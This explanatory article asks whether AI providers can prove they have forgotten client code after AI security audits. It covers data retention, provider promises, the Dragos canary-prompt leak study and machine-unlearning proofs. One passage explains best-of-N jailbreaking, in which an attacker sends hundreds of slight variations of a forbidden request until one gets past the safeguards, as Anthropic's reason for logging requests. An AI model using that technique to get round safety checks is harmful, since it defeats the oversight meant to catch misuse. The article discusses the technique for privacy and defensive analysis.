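# Can a frontier model provably forget a client's code after a security audit?

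## Where can a client's code remain after an AI security audit?

An AI security audit uses an AI model to search a client's source code for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. The companies that run the strongest models, known as frontier models, now sell these audits. Anthropic's Claude Security can read up to eight code repositories in one project and then check new changes as programmers submit them, according to the company's *Use Claude Security*. OpenAI's competing service, *Codex Security*, was in research preview in late 2026.

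An AI security audit usually requires the client to send private code to the provider, the company that runs the model. Clients want the provider to promise to keep nothing from the code and not to train future models on it. Providers make such promises, with exceptions. Whether an outsider can check these promises depends first on where the code goes, because a check on one place can miss a copy in another.

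Source code is often a trade secret. A company's fraud-detection rules, for example, lose much of their value once a competitor can reproduce them. Repositories also tend to contain credentials, such as a database password that a programmer saved years ago and nobody removed. The audit itself produces a list of working attacks on flaws the client has not yet fixed, and that list can be more dangerous than the code.

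Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) relays an account from unnamed people that some large companies were restricting their use of AI models by September 2026. In this account, Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable guarantee of zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to store prompts and outputs after processing a request. The chipmaker Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and used its own Nemotron models for internal work, and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. None of the companies had commented when the story ran. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* traces the dispute to June, when Anthropic gained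 the right to retain customer data from its Fable model to detect misuse. A few weeks later Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reported that more companies were looking to open models, which a company can download and run on its own machines.

### Why a deployed model does not learn from what it reads

A language model does not remember a client's code as a human auditor would, though people often fear that it will.

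The model consists of a very long list of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure for computing with them. Text enters as tokens, which are chunks of a few characters each. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. This process is inference, and in symbols each step computes

p(next token | context, θ)

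where θ stands for the weights and the context is all the text the model has to work with at that moment: instructions, files and its own earlier output. The context window is the most text that fits, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* includes a window of one million tokens among the available features.

Inference uses θ and leaves it exactly as it was. Training changes it. A training program feeds a text x through the model, measures how badly the model predicted that text (the loss, L), and moves every weight a little in the direction that makes the loss smaller. In its simplest form the update is

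θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old, x)

where η sets the size of the step. The client's code appears nowhere in this formula unless somebody puts it into x. So code reaches the weights only if someone later trains on the transcript (the stored record of what went into the model and what came out, including files and tool results) or on derived data, meaning anything made from the code that is not a copy of it, such as a summary or a synthetic training example. If a model seems to remember last week's audit, then some piece of software has put the code, or notes about it, back into the context.

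Whether a company trains on a transcript depends on its policy, which can depend on the type of account the auditor used. Under Anthropic's *Data usage* terms, the company does not train generative models on code that commercial customers send to Claude Code, its programming tool, unless they opt in. It does train on data from individual accounts (the Free, Pro and Max plans) whose owners have turned on the training setting. A freelance auditor who opens a client's repository from such an account therefore makes the code available for training, regardless of the client's own contract with Anthropic. Since March 2023, OpenAI has likewise not trained on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in.

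### One audit, step by step

Suppose a payments company has 500,000 lines of code. At ten tokens a line, that is about 5 million tokens, five times the size of a one-million-token context window, so the auditing software divides the work among 200 agent sessions. In each session, the model requests an action, such as opening a file or running a test, ordinary software carries it out, and the result joins the context for the next request. If each session read only its own share of the code once, it would take in 25,000 tokens, but sessions overlap because many parts of a program depend on the same few files. If each session reads 100,000 tokens instead, the average line of code enters four different contexts.

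Before any of that, the code has to reach a sandbox, an isolated machine where the agent can open files and run programs. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, each cloud session starts on a fresh virtual machine with the repository cloned onto it. An audit built on these sessions could therefore create 200 clones. A clone can also contain old code. When a user uploads a full clone from a local machine, Anthropic includes the history of all branches. On most platforms the upload leaves out uncommitted edits to files whose names suggest they hold passwords or keys, but it includes any version that a programmer once committed, so the payments company could send a password that it deleted from its code three years ago. Codex Security deliberately scans the repository's history for existing flaws.

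Sandboxes are usually short-lived. According to *Limits and lifecycle*, Mistral deletes its web coding agent's sandbox when a session stops, times out or fails, while Anthropic may keep data from its code-execution containers for up to 30 days. Even a short-lived sandbox can put code at risk. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's coding agent that could have exposed the access tokens its containers used to fetch code. Someone who stole such a token may be able to access the repository itself.

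Files pass from the sandbox into the context, which sits in the memory of the provider's chips while they process a request. The model usually keeps no state between requests, so the software resends the whole context each time. Suppose a session of the payments audit makes 40 requests while its context grows evenly to 100,000 tokens. Those requests contain about 2 million tokens in total, and the requests from all 200 sessions contain about 400 million, about 80 times the size of the codebase. A log that stored every request in full would hold dozens of copies of the files that each session opened first.

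The prompt cache avoids repeating all that computation. As the model processes each token, it produces intermediate numbers, called keys and values, which it needs again for every later token. The provider stores them so that the next request can skip processing the text it shares with the last one. Anthropic keeps them in memory until the cache expires, and OpenAI may store them in encrypted form for at most 24 hours on the machines that hold the chips. The keys and values are not readable text, but they encode the client's code token by token, so it is prudent to count them as a copy.

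Tool outputs also become part of the transcript, including search results, compiler errors, test output and sometimes a real customer record from a test database. Transcripts can last much longer than sandboxes. In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, they persist until the customer deletes them. Claude Code also saves its transcripts unencrypted on the user's own computer for 30 days by default, and the provider has no control over that copy.

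Some agents also write memory files, which are notes that a later session loads into its context. With Anthropic's memory tool, these files stay in the client's own storage. The hosted audit products keep a similar record called a threat model, which describes how attackers could reach the system, where its sensitive data is, and which parts of it trust one another. For the payments company, this might be two pages long and contain no code, but an attacker would find it more useful than most of the source files.

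The provider's servers also keep request logs. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives 30 days as the normal limit for API inputs and outputs. OpenAI's abuse-detection logs have the same default limit and can include prompts and the results of automated classifiers.

Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, even when the customer otherwise has ZDR. It argues in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* that this is necessary because some attacks become visible only when many requests are analysed together. Staff may read the stored data only if a system has flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Claude Security runs on a Mythos model and does not support ZDR. Security audits also resemble the misuse that the monitoring is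 meant to catch, because they look for ways to break into software. Anthropic tells users of its do-it-yourself audit plugin to expect safety classifiers to flag some requests on Fable models. A flag does not necessarily lead to longer storage, but Anthropic may keep flagged sessions for up to two years, and a legitimate audit seems more likely than most work to be flagged.

Backups are the least documented place where a client's code can remain. Any large service regularly copies its storage so it can recover from a failure, and deleting a record from the live system does not remove it from existing copies. The record stays in those copies until the provider overwrites or destroys them. Anthropic lists retention periods by feature, with no entry for backups.

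The audit ends with a findings report. In Claude Security, each finding includes the file and line numbers, an explanation of how an attacker would exploit the flaw, and advice on fixing it. If the payments audit produced 150 findings of 1,000 tokens each, the report would be 3 percent of the size of the code. Clients can have new findings sent automatically to Slack or a bug-tracking system, and the plugin writes its report to the client's disk in several formats. When Anthropic retired the first version of Claude Security in November 2026, it copied the findings of most projects into new ones and archived the originals. Afterward, members with permission to view all projects could see findings from projects that had been private, even for repositories they could not open on GitHub.

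Companies other than the model provider may also handle the code. A client can buy access to a model through a reseller such as Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon processes the data under its own retention rules, or through a router, a service that passes requests on to various providers. Providers also use subcontractors. For some regional traffic, for example, OpenAI has the network company Cloudflare decrypt incoming requests. Outside tools that an agent calls during the audit follow their own policies too, so a deletion request to the provider may reach only some of the companies that handled the code.

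Who can access the code and how it could enter training depend on where it remains. The table covers what is technically possible, which is more than the providers' rules allow.

| Place | Who could read it | How it could feed training |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The client's users; staff who administer the machines | Someone copies files out before deletion |
| Context and prompt cache | Staff who control the chips and the serving software | Unlikely, since the data are short-lived and not in the form of text |
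| Transcripts and tool outputs | The client's account holders; provider staff with database access | Directly: a record of an agent at work is ready-made training material |
| Memory files and threat model | Whoever controls the storage | Through any later transcript that loads them |
| Request logs | Provider engineers | Someone adds the logs to a training set, with or without permission |
| Safety-monitoring store | Approved reviewers, for flagged content | Flagged cases become examples for a misuse classifier |
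| Backups | Storage administrators | Someone restores a backup after the deletion date |
| Findings report | The client's team; every tool that receives it | As derived data: pairs of flaws and fixes make good exercises |
| Resellers, routers and subcontractors | Their staff, under their own contracts | Through their own products, or by sale to others |

### Three claims inside one promise

"We keep nothing and we do not train on your code" contains three claims, any of which can be false while the others are true.

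"No stored copy" means that no sandbox, transcript, log or backup still contains the code. "No trace in weights" means that the provider's weights are what they would have been if nobody had trained on the code or on anything made from it. "No derived data" means that no other data from the audit remains, such as findings, summaries, classifier verdicts, statistics and synthetic examples.

If the provider trains a new model on the payments company's transcripts in March and deletes every transcript in April, no stored copy remains, but the new model's weights still hold a trace of them. If it instead keeps the logs for 30 days and never trains on them, a stored copy exists for those 30 days but the weights hold no trace. The provider might also delete the code and train on nothing, but keep a note that this client's refund service trusts an unchecked field. That note would be enough to break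 the third claim and to interest a thief.

The published commitments are clearest about storage and training. Anthropic defines zero data retention (ZDR) as not storing prompts and responses after it has returned an answer, and both Anthropic and OpenAI rule out training on business customers' data by default. The commitments are looser for derived data such as metadata, which both companies collect about how corporate customers use their services. Anthropic describes its metadata as aggregated, anonymised and not used for training, but Tom's Hardware found it hard to learn exactly what such metadata contain.

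## What do AI companies promise about retention, and have the promises held?

In contracts and help pages, providers make the promise to keep nothing in narrower pieces. A client may get any of six commitments:

- No storage: the provider writes no copy of the prompts and outputs once it has answered.
- No staff access: no employee reads them, although software may.
- No training: the provider does not use them to change any model's weights.
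- Deletion by a date: the provider does store them, and destroys them after a set time.
- No onward transfer: the provider passes them to no other company.
- Nothing derived: the provider keeps no summaries, labels or statistics made from them.

A provider that bars its staff from reading code may still run every line through a classifier. Clients tend to assume that "zero data retention" covers all six promises, but it covers only storage, and the other five need separate clauses.

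### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for its most capable models took effect on 9 June 2026 on every platform that offers them. The rule tied retention to the model instead of the customer. It changed retention only for clients with zero data retention (ZDR), because Anthropic already kept other customers' data. It first applied to two models: Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with extra safeguards and is open to everyone.

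Anthropic says it needs to analyse many requests together to catch attacks such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 1 percent chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. A filter that checks each request alone and keeps no record of it cannot count the attempts. Anthropic makes the same argument about espionage and data extortion, where the individual steps can look like ordinary technical work.

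OpenAI agrees with this diagnosis. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes Aleah Houze, the company's head of product policy, describing a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. The two companies disagree about the remedy. In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that its rule would be unpopular and would put its business at real risk, especially if competitors did not follow. A week later, OpenAI announced that it would not follow Anthropic's rule.

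Anthropic's *Covered Models* contains the current retention terms. By 9 November 2026 its list had grown to six models: Mythos and Fable, each in versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2. In June, Anthropic said it would keep data for 30 days. It now says at least 30 days, followed by automatic deletion unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires it to keep the data. This is a weaker commitment than it sounds, because a minimum sets the earliest date of deletion but not the latest.

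ZDR is unavailable in any workspace (a subdivision of a customer's account) with access to a covered model, so a client that wants ZDR for an older model needs a separate workspace. If the client buys directly from Anthropic, Anthropic holds the copy, but if it buys through Amazon Bedrock or Google's equivalent, the copy stays in the client's own cloud environment.

Anthropic limits which staff may view customers' data, and the reviewers' tools block exporting, copying and downloading. Eligible organisations can get a log of each time someone opened their data. This log is the closest thing to evidence a client gets, but Anthropic produces it and the client has nothing to check it against.

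As a temporary exception, Anthropic is offering eligible customers ZDR on the Fable models for their own internal business applications until it finishes introducing a system that can leave the monitoring data in storage the customer controls. Anthropic can change or withdraw the offer. It excludes the Mythos models, and therefore Claude Security, which runs on one. A company that scans its own code with the do-it-yourself plugin on a Fable model might qualify. A consultancy that audits other companies' code would have to ask whether Anthropic regards that as an internal application.

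### OpenAI's promise and its exception

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI promised eligible API customers that it does not retain prompts or responses after processing a request, that its staff cannot review them, and that it does not train on enterprise data unless the customer opts in. It was also testing Private Safety Processing, a system for catching misuse that spreads over many requests. Automated software looks for patterns in content that the customer stores, or that OpenAI stores under encryption keys the customer holds. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to show them more.

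The promise has one stated exception. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible cases and has people review them, even under ZDR. A security audit of source code will almost never trigger this exception. Still, the exception means that requests under ZDR pass through software that can copy their content into storage under a set rule, and a client has to trust that the rule is as narrow as OpenAI describes.

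Houze also said in the briefing that the system does not cover people on the Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, who keep their existing settings. A client that wants to use Codex Security should therefore get written confirmation that ZDR covers both the product and the client's type of account, which OpenAI's August commitment does not establish.

| Commitment | Anthropic, covered models on standard terms | OpenAI, ZDR for eligible API customers |
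|---|---|---|
| No storage | No | Yes, except flagged images |
| No staff access | Approved reviewers may read flagged content | Yes, except flagged images |
| No training | Yes | Yes, unless the customer opts in |
| Deletion by a date | After at least 30 days, with exceptions for investigations and legal duties | Arises only for flagged images |
| No onward transfer | No: subcontractors handle some data | No: subcontractors handle some data |
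| Nothing derived | No: metadata and safety verdicts remain | No: metadata and safety alerts remain |

### Training clauses and the right to inspect

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company "may not train models on Customer Content from Services", where customer content means inputs and outputs. This is broader in one respect than the Claude Code documentation, which rules out training *generative* models, because it also covers models that don't generate anything, such as classifiers that detect misuse.

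The definition does not explicitly cover derived data, such as a classifier's verdict on the payments company's code or a programming exercise that an engineer writes after noticing a common kind of flaw in many clients' audits. Neither is something the company submitted or the model answered. A lawyer could argue that the clause protects anything made from an input, but a client that wants this protection should ask for explicit wording.

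Some business customers have a contractual right to check how Anthropic handles personal data. Businesses that accept Anthropic's commercial terms also accept its *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), which includes the European Union's Standard Contractual Clauses, according to Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?* These clauses are model terms for sending personal data out of the EU. When a customer sends such data to a service provider, they require the provider to allow inspections at reasonable intervals or when there are signs of non-compliance. The customer may do the inspection itself or appoint an independent inspector, and it may consider the provider's certifications when deciding whether to inspect.

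That right covers personal data, and most source code isn't personal data. But Git, which records a repository's history, stores the author's name and email address with every change, so a European client whose repository went to Anthropic has some basis for asking how the company handled it. An American client with no European staff or customers has only the inspection rights it negotiated. Clients who use Claude through another company's platform are under that company's terms and would have to send the request there.

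### A court can stop the deletion

A court order can prevent a provider from deleting data on time. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper and other publishers later argued that chats users had deleted might contain copies of their articles, and on 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, of the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this forced it to break its privacy commitments to people uninvolved in the case. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection on 26 June.

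The order covered users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers on ordinary terms. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu customers, or API customers with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. If a start-up sent its code through the API on ordinary terms on 14 May 2025, OpenAI's 30-day deletion policy should have cleared the logs by 13 June. OpenAI still had them on 26 September, 135 days after they arrived, when its duty to save new logs ended. It then had to keep the logs it had already set aside for the case.

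Courts can also order a company to hand over stored data. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed.

ZDR customers were unaffected because OpenAI had no logs of their requests to preserve. This is the strongest practical argument for ZDR over a short retention period, and for clients it is also an argument against Anthropic's rule. Since June 2026, Anthropic's servers have held the most recent 30 days of code from clients who used to have ZDR and now use a covered model directly from the company. A lawsuit that doesn't involve those clients could keep their code there for much longer.

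### What Dragos found with two million baited prompts

Contracts and court records show what companies have committed to do. The best public test of what happens to prompts in practice comes from Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems from hackers. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the team Moore leads there sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained a canary, a unique string the team would recognise if it turned up again.

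The canaries were web links, server names, passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The keys worked, but they opened empty accounts that recorded every attempt to use them. Each key appeared in exactly one request, so a login with it meant that somebody had read that request. The team could then look up the model, router and privacy setting used for it.

The team also tried to map the path that each request took. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the team put a link to an image on its own server into each request, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address and the time of access. The team also sent slightly malformed requests. When a router received an error from the next company along, it wrapped that error in one of its own, and the layers revealed the chain of companies. The team traced about 2,000 routes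 this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

Three companies that run models for others had intruders and didn't know until Dragos told them. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July. In the largest break-in, the attacker took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos thinks the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived. If so, a zero data retention (ZDR) setting could not have helped, because the attacker took the data before the provider decided what to store. In the other two break-ins, some of the stolen requests did carry a ZDR flag.

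The thieves tested some keys within hours, searched the empty accounts for more credentials and tried to add their own users so they could return. Real customers' requests were passing through the same machines, and Dragos is almost certain that the thieves copied those too.

Other prompts leaked without any break-in. On one marketplace for AI computing, which sends requests to the cheapest seller, some sellers offered models at the lowest price, then logged and read the prompts they received. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes one seller, working from a Mac on a home connection in France, who took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand. One planted key had reached the marketplace through a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling customers. The router's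 operator has since told Dragos that it stopped.

Dragos's most direct evidence on ZDR concerns a Chinese AI lab that it did not name. The lab's systems opened the planted links in over half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models. Among prompts marked "no data collection" or ZDR, the share was about two-thirds, when it should have been close to zero if the setting had worked. The same thing happened when Dragos bought the lab's models from American hosting companies. A program on a different cloud also later tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, which is worse for anyone sending code. This happened only with this lab's models.

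A fetched link is weaker evidence than a stolen key, and its strength depends on when the fetch happened. A system that opens a link while handling the request may store nothing, but one that returns days later must have kept at least the link. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports scrapers returning on a schedule two or three days after the request. In its clearest case of storage, somebody posted the secret link from a prompt in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the prompt was sent. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. Apart from the prompt itself, Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link. Dragos concludes that the person was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. A log of extracted links could also explain the post, but either way part of the prompt had been stored for 24 days.

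One company has kept a log of that kind. On 24 November the Chinese lab MiniMax explained that its security monitoring had extracted and stored links from some requests that other companies forwarded to it, including ZDR requests, and had automatically opened some of the links. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a report by the anoni.net community, relays this explanation and MiniMax's statement that it had switched off the mechanism on the paths it had confirmed and deleted the recorded links. It is not public whether MiniMax is the lab that Dragos tested. At any provider, though, a security team could plausibly build a tool to catch malicious links without anyone checking it against the retention policy, which would make the policy false.

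### What the providers and OpenRouter did next

OpenRouter routes requests to many hosting providers. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (22 November 2026) reports that it removed three providers, withdrew zero-data-retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution, and notified every customer who might be affected. An endpoint is the address at which one provider offers one model. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems. It is adapting Dragos's method for continuous use, and an endpoint must pass validation before it regains ZDR status. This requirement amounts to an admission that the label had previously rested largely on what providers declared about themselves.

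Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has named its three providers or said whether they are the same three. The missing names make the findings hard for outsiders to check. But OpenRouter had every commercial reason to dispute them and acted instead, and three companies have since described incidents of their own, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, sets side by side. They failed in quite different ways:

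- At Together AI, an AI coding agent working on a public repository published an access token by mistake. Someone used it to download samples of prompts that the company had stored, mainly from four days in June and July, and searched them for credentials.
- At Phala, an attacker took over a server that was running without its full protections and could read requests as the server processed them, from 21 October to 8 November.
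- At Novita, a routing error sent more requests than intended to MiniMax's own service, where others may have read or stored them.

If Together had stored no samples, the leaked token would have exposed none. Together has since made zero data retention (ZDR) the default for new accounts. A no-storage policy would not have helped at Phala, even if followed perfectly, because the attacker was reading live traffic. Novita's failure was passing data on to another party, which ZDR does not address.

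### How far this bears on a direct contract with a frontier lab

Dragos tested routers, marketplace sellers, companies that host other companies' models, and some large American providers. The three break-ins were all at hosting providers. Dragos did not name the large American providers, so a client of Anthropic or OpenAI cannot look up how its provider did. The only result described in any detail is that a large American provider was still visiting a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service. That may be harmless, because a search service could simply add any web address it comes across to the list of pages it visits, but this address came from a customer's prompt.

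A client that buys directly from the lab avoids the risk that a reseller logs its requests or a router quietly forwards them. Dragos calls buying directly the smallest exposure available, which is a good reason to pay more and skip the intermediaries for a security audit. The experiment doesn't justify assuming that Anthropic or OpenAI ignore their own retention settings. The lab in the Dragos data ignored its settings, or had systems that did, but the rate at one company is weak evidence of the rate at another.

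The break-ins are a better guide to what could happen at a frontier lab. Three companies told customers something untrue for weeks or months, and as far as anyone knows, they believed it. A frontier lab has more security staff than a small hosting company, but it is also a far more attractive target. Its promise not to store code covers only its own actions, not those of an intruder.

### Why a silent canary proves little

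A client could copy the method and plant a fake key in its repository before an audit. Use of the key would suggest a leak, once the client had ruled out the auditor. An agent searching for exposed credentials may well test the ones it finds, so a login from the sandbox during the audit is no cause for alarm. The client should also put a different key in each copy of the repository. If the payments company put the same key in all 200 of its clones, a login next month would show that the key had leaked, but not from which clone.

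If nobody uses the key, the client has learned much less. A canary reacts to use, and most logs sit on a disk where nobody opens them. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the provider keeps a log it should not, and let u be the probability that such a log would lead somebody to use the key while the client is watching. If the key stays quiet, the probability that the log exists becomes

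p(1 − u) / (p(1 − u) + 1 − p)

Suppose the initial probability p that the log was kept is 0.3, and u is the chance that someone would have used a planted key if it was. If thieves were reading the log and trying every key in it, u might be 0.9, and an unused key would lower the probability to about 4 percent. If an engineer opens the log once a year to fix a fault, u might be 0.05, and the probability would fall only to 29 percent. Planting more keys hardly helps, because they would all be in the same unread log.

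## What would it take to prove that something has been forgotten?

To get better evidence than an unused canary, a client first needs an exact definition of forgetting. Researchers have defined this for model weights and for stored records. Both definitions compare the provider's actual state with the state it would be in if the client had never sent the code.

### Matching a model that never saw the code

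A model has forgotten a record if it could equally well have come from training without that record. The standard for comparison is exact retraining, which means training again from the same starting point on everything except the record. Because software randomly shuffles the data, two runs on the same data usually give different models. Training without the client's code therefore gives a spread of possible models, and a provider's method for removing the code should give nearly the same spread if it works.

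Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, turned this idea into a pair of inequalities, which they call certified removal:

Pr[U(A(D), D, x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D without x) ∈ S] + δ

Pr[A(D without x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), D, x) ∈ S] + δ

Here D is the training data and x is the record to remove. A is the training algorithm, so A(D) is the model trained on everything and A(D without x) is the model retrained without x. U is the removal procedure, which takes the trained model, the data and the record and returns a new model. S is any set of possible models, and both inequalities must hold for every S. ε limits how much more likely any outcome can be under one procedure than under the other, and δ allows a small excess over that limit.

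Suppose the payments company's code contains an odd refund limit of 7,350 dollars, and S is the set of models that fill in this number when given the surrounding code. Say 1 percent of models retrained without the code would also fill it in. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, at most 1.1 percent of models may do so after removal. With ε = 3 the maximum is about 20 percent, and with ε = 5 it is above 100 percent, so it rules out nothing. A removal certified with a large ε can therefore guarantee very little.

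The converse inequality rules out removal that goes too far. If no model produced 7,350 after removal, the upper limit would hold, but the converse would fail, because a model that guessed the number could not have gone through removal.

The new weights can be close to the retrained ones and still reveal that a record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a simple model with a separate weight for each record, where the weight is exactly zero unless the model was trained on that record. Shrinking that weight from 1 to 0.0001 brings the model very near the retrained one, but the nonzero value still shows that the record was there. Their remedy is to add random noise during the original training. When a removal request arrives, they move the weights one calculated step towards the retrained solution, and the noise hides the small remaining error. They built this for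 linear models, and the proof doesn't directly apply to all the weights of a frontier model. The error can also grow in proportion to the number of removals, but the provider has to choose the amount of noise in advance.

Differential privacy adds enough noise during training that no single record changes the model much, which makes removing a record unnecessary. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out that a deployed language model trained without it cannot acquire the guarantee later, and that the noise makes large models worse. The guarantee also weakens as the number of records to be forgotten grows. If the limit on one record's influence is ε, the limit for k records is kε. The payments company's code might make up 1,000 training records, so even a respectable ε of 0.1 per record would become 100 for the whole codebase, which is too high to be useful.

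A client cannot test the inequalities by examining the provider's model, because the inequalities compare two distributions of models and the client sees only one model from one of them. The retrained model usually does not exist, since providers use other removal procedures to avoid the cost of retraining. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions of this kind generally not auditable for that reason. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that some methods supply stronger evidence, but the provider has to prepare for them before or during training.

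Even the reference can be ambiguous. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that the outcome of a removal procedure that uses only the data to be forgotten can depend on the order of the model's training data, which whoever runs the procedure often doesn't know. This finding does not cover procedures that also use the remaining data, or models whose developers prepared for removal during training.

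### One set of weights, two histories

If the weights alone cannot settle the matter, a provider might offer a complete log of a training run that never used the code. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that such a log isn't enough either:

1. Training is a chain of small updates. If a log holds the weights at every step and the batch of records behind each update, a verifier can recompute the updates one by one.
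2. Different hardware rounds numbers differently, so the verifier has to accept a small error at each step.
3. Each update depends on the average effect of the records in the batch, and different batches can have almost the same average.
4. An owner who holds the genuine log can therefore replace every batch that contains the record with a batch that does not, and leave the weights untouched.

The same weights now have one training history that includes the record and another that omits it, and both pass the check. Thudi and colleagues conclude that forgetting is a property of the procedure that produced the weights. An owner can at most show that it ran a particular procedure, and outsiders must be able to audit that procedure. This applies to certified removal too, since a proof about the removal procedure U doesn't help a client unless somebody checks that the provider ran U.

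Large batches of records have similar average effects. If the effects of single records vary around their mean with variance σ², the chance that the average effect of a batch of b records differs from that mean by more than τ is at most σ²/(bτ²). With σ² = 1 and τ = 0.1, this bound is 10 percent for a batch of 1,000 and 0.1 percent for a batch of 100,000.

A training log is easiest to forge when the client's code duplicates public code. If the payments company's repository includes a file from a public library, the provider could list its training copy as the public one, and the log would pass with no error. No secret would be lost, since the file is already public. The company's fraud-detection rules have no public copy, so a forger would have to find different records that happen to push the weights in the same direction.

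Later work suggests that forging is harder than it first appeared. Thudi and colleagues had tested it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They drew random batches, kept the closest match and reached errors of about one in a million. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the errors of honest recomputation on four networks with up to 5.7 million weights. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the forged error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in two common number formats, and about 100 times in the coarser bfloat16 format. An informed verifier would notice errors this large.

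The gap between forged and honest errors nearly closed when the forger had to replace only one record in a batch of 100 and training used bfloat16. Some forged errors were then as small as honest ones, although the results varied a lot during training. Choosing the tolerance is also difficult. A verifier who set it at one in 100 million after calibrating on one graphics card would reject honest training from another card, where the error could reach one in a million. Suliman and colleagues report that Baluta and colleagues had argued for requiring zero error, which existing forging methods cannot reach. Suliman and colleagues' own tests confirm that honest recomputation can reach it, but only on the original type of hardware with the right settings.

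In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove that the volume of possible records that would mimic a given update within a tolerance τ shrinks in proportion to τ^((d−r)/2), where d is how many numbers describe a record and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. In linear regression r is 2, so with d = 100 and τ = 0.01 the factor is 10⁻⁹⁸. They infer that a forger would need strange-looking records, which a statistical check could catch. But the theorem concerns records drawn at random, while a forger searches for a match. It also treats records as points in continuous space, whereas source code is made of discrete tokens.

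So the conclusion about weights still holds, but forged logs look like a smaller threat than they did in 2021, at least when the verifier can use the original type of hardware. The provider could hide the payments company's files more easily if it scattered them through a long training run, one per batch, than if it ran a short training run on those files alone. The check also requires the provider to hand over its training data and a long series of copies of its weights, which are among the most valuable things it owns.

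### What a provider would have to delete

Stored records need a different definition, because a provider's servers hold far more than weights. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, compare two worlds. In the real world, a client sends data to a collector and later asks for its deletion. In the ideal world, the client stays silent throughout. The collector is deletion-compliant if nobody can tell the two worlds apart from the collector's memory and everything the rest of the world has seen. In symbols, for every test T,

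|Pr[T(real) = 1] − Pr[T(ideal) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount

where T(real) = 1 means that the test, given the evidence from the real world, answers "the client was here". The condition must hold however much computing power the test uses.

This is a demanding standard, and it reaches several things that a provider's deletion routine could easily miss:

- Derived data has to go. A note that the payments company's refund service trusts an unchecked field would distinguish the two worlds. Garg and colleagues go further here than their reading of the EU's data protection law, which they take to require deletion of the data but not of what the collector made from it.
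- The collector may not pass the data to outsiders, because it cannot undo that. A weaker version of the definition allows sharing if the collector forwards deletion requests.
- The layout of storage matters. An empty stretch of disk between two other clients' files can reveal the size of the deleted one, so the collector needs data structures whose layout does not depend on the order of past operations.

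Read literally, the definition would also forbid the provider from keeping an invoice showing that the payments company had bought an audit. Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, object that it combines deletion with a strong privacy requirement, that no observer may learn the data ever existed, and propose a version that covers only deletion. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) similarly separates two standards. Its notion of deletion as control covers people who have talked to others about their data, so it suits a client that has already sent its audit findings to Slack.

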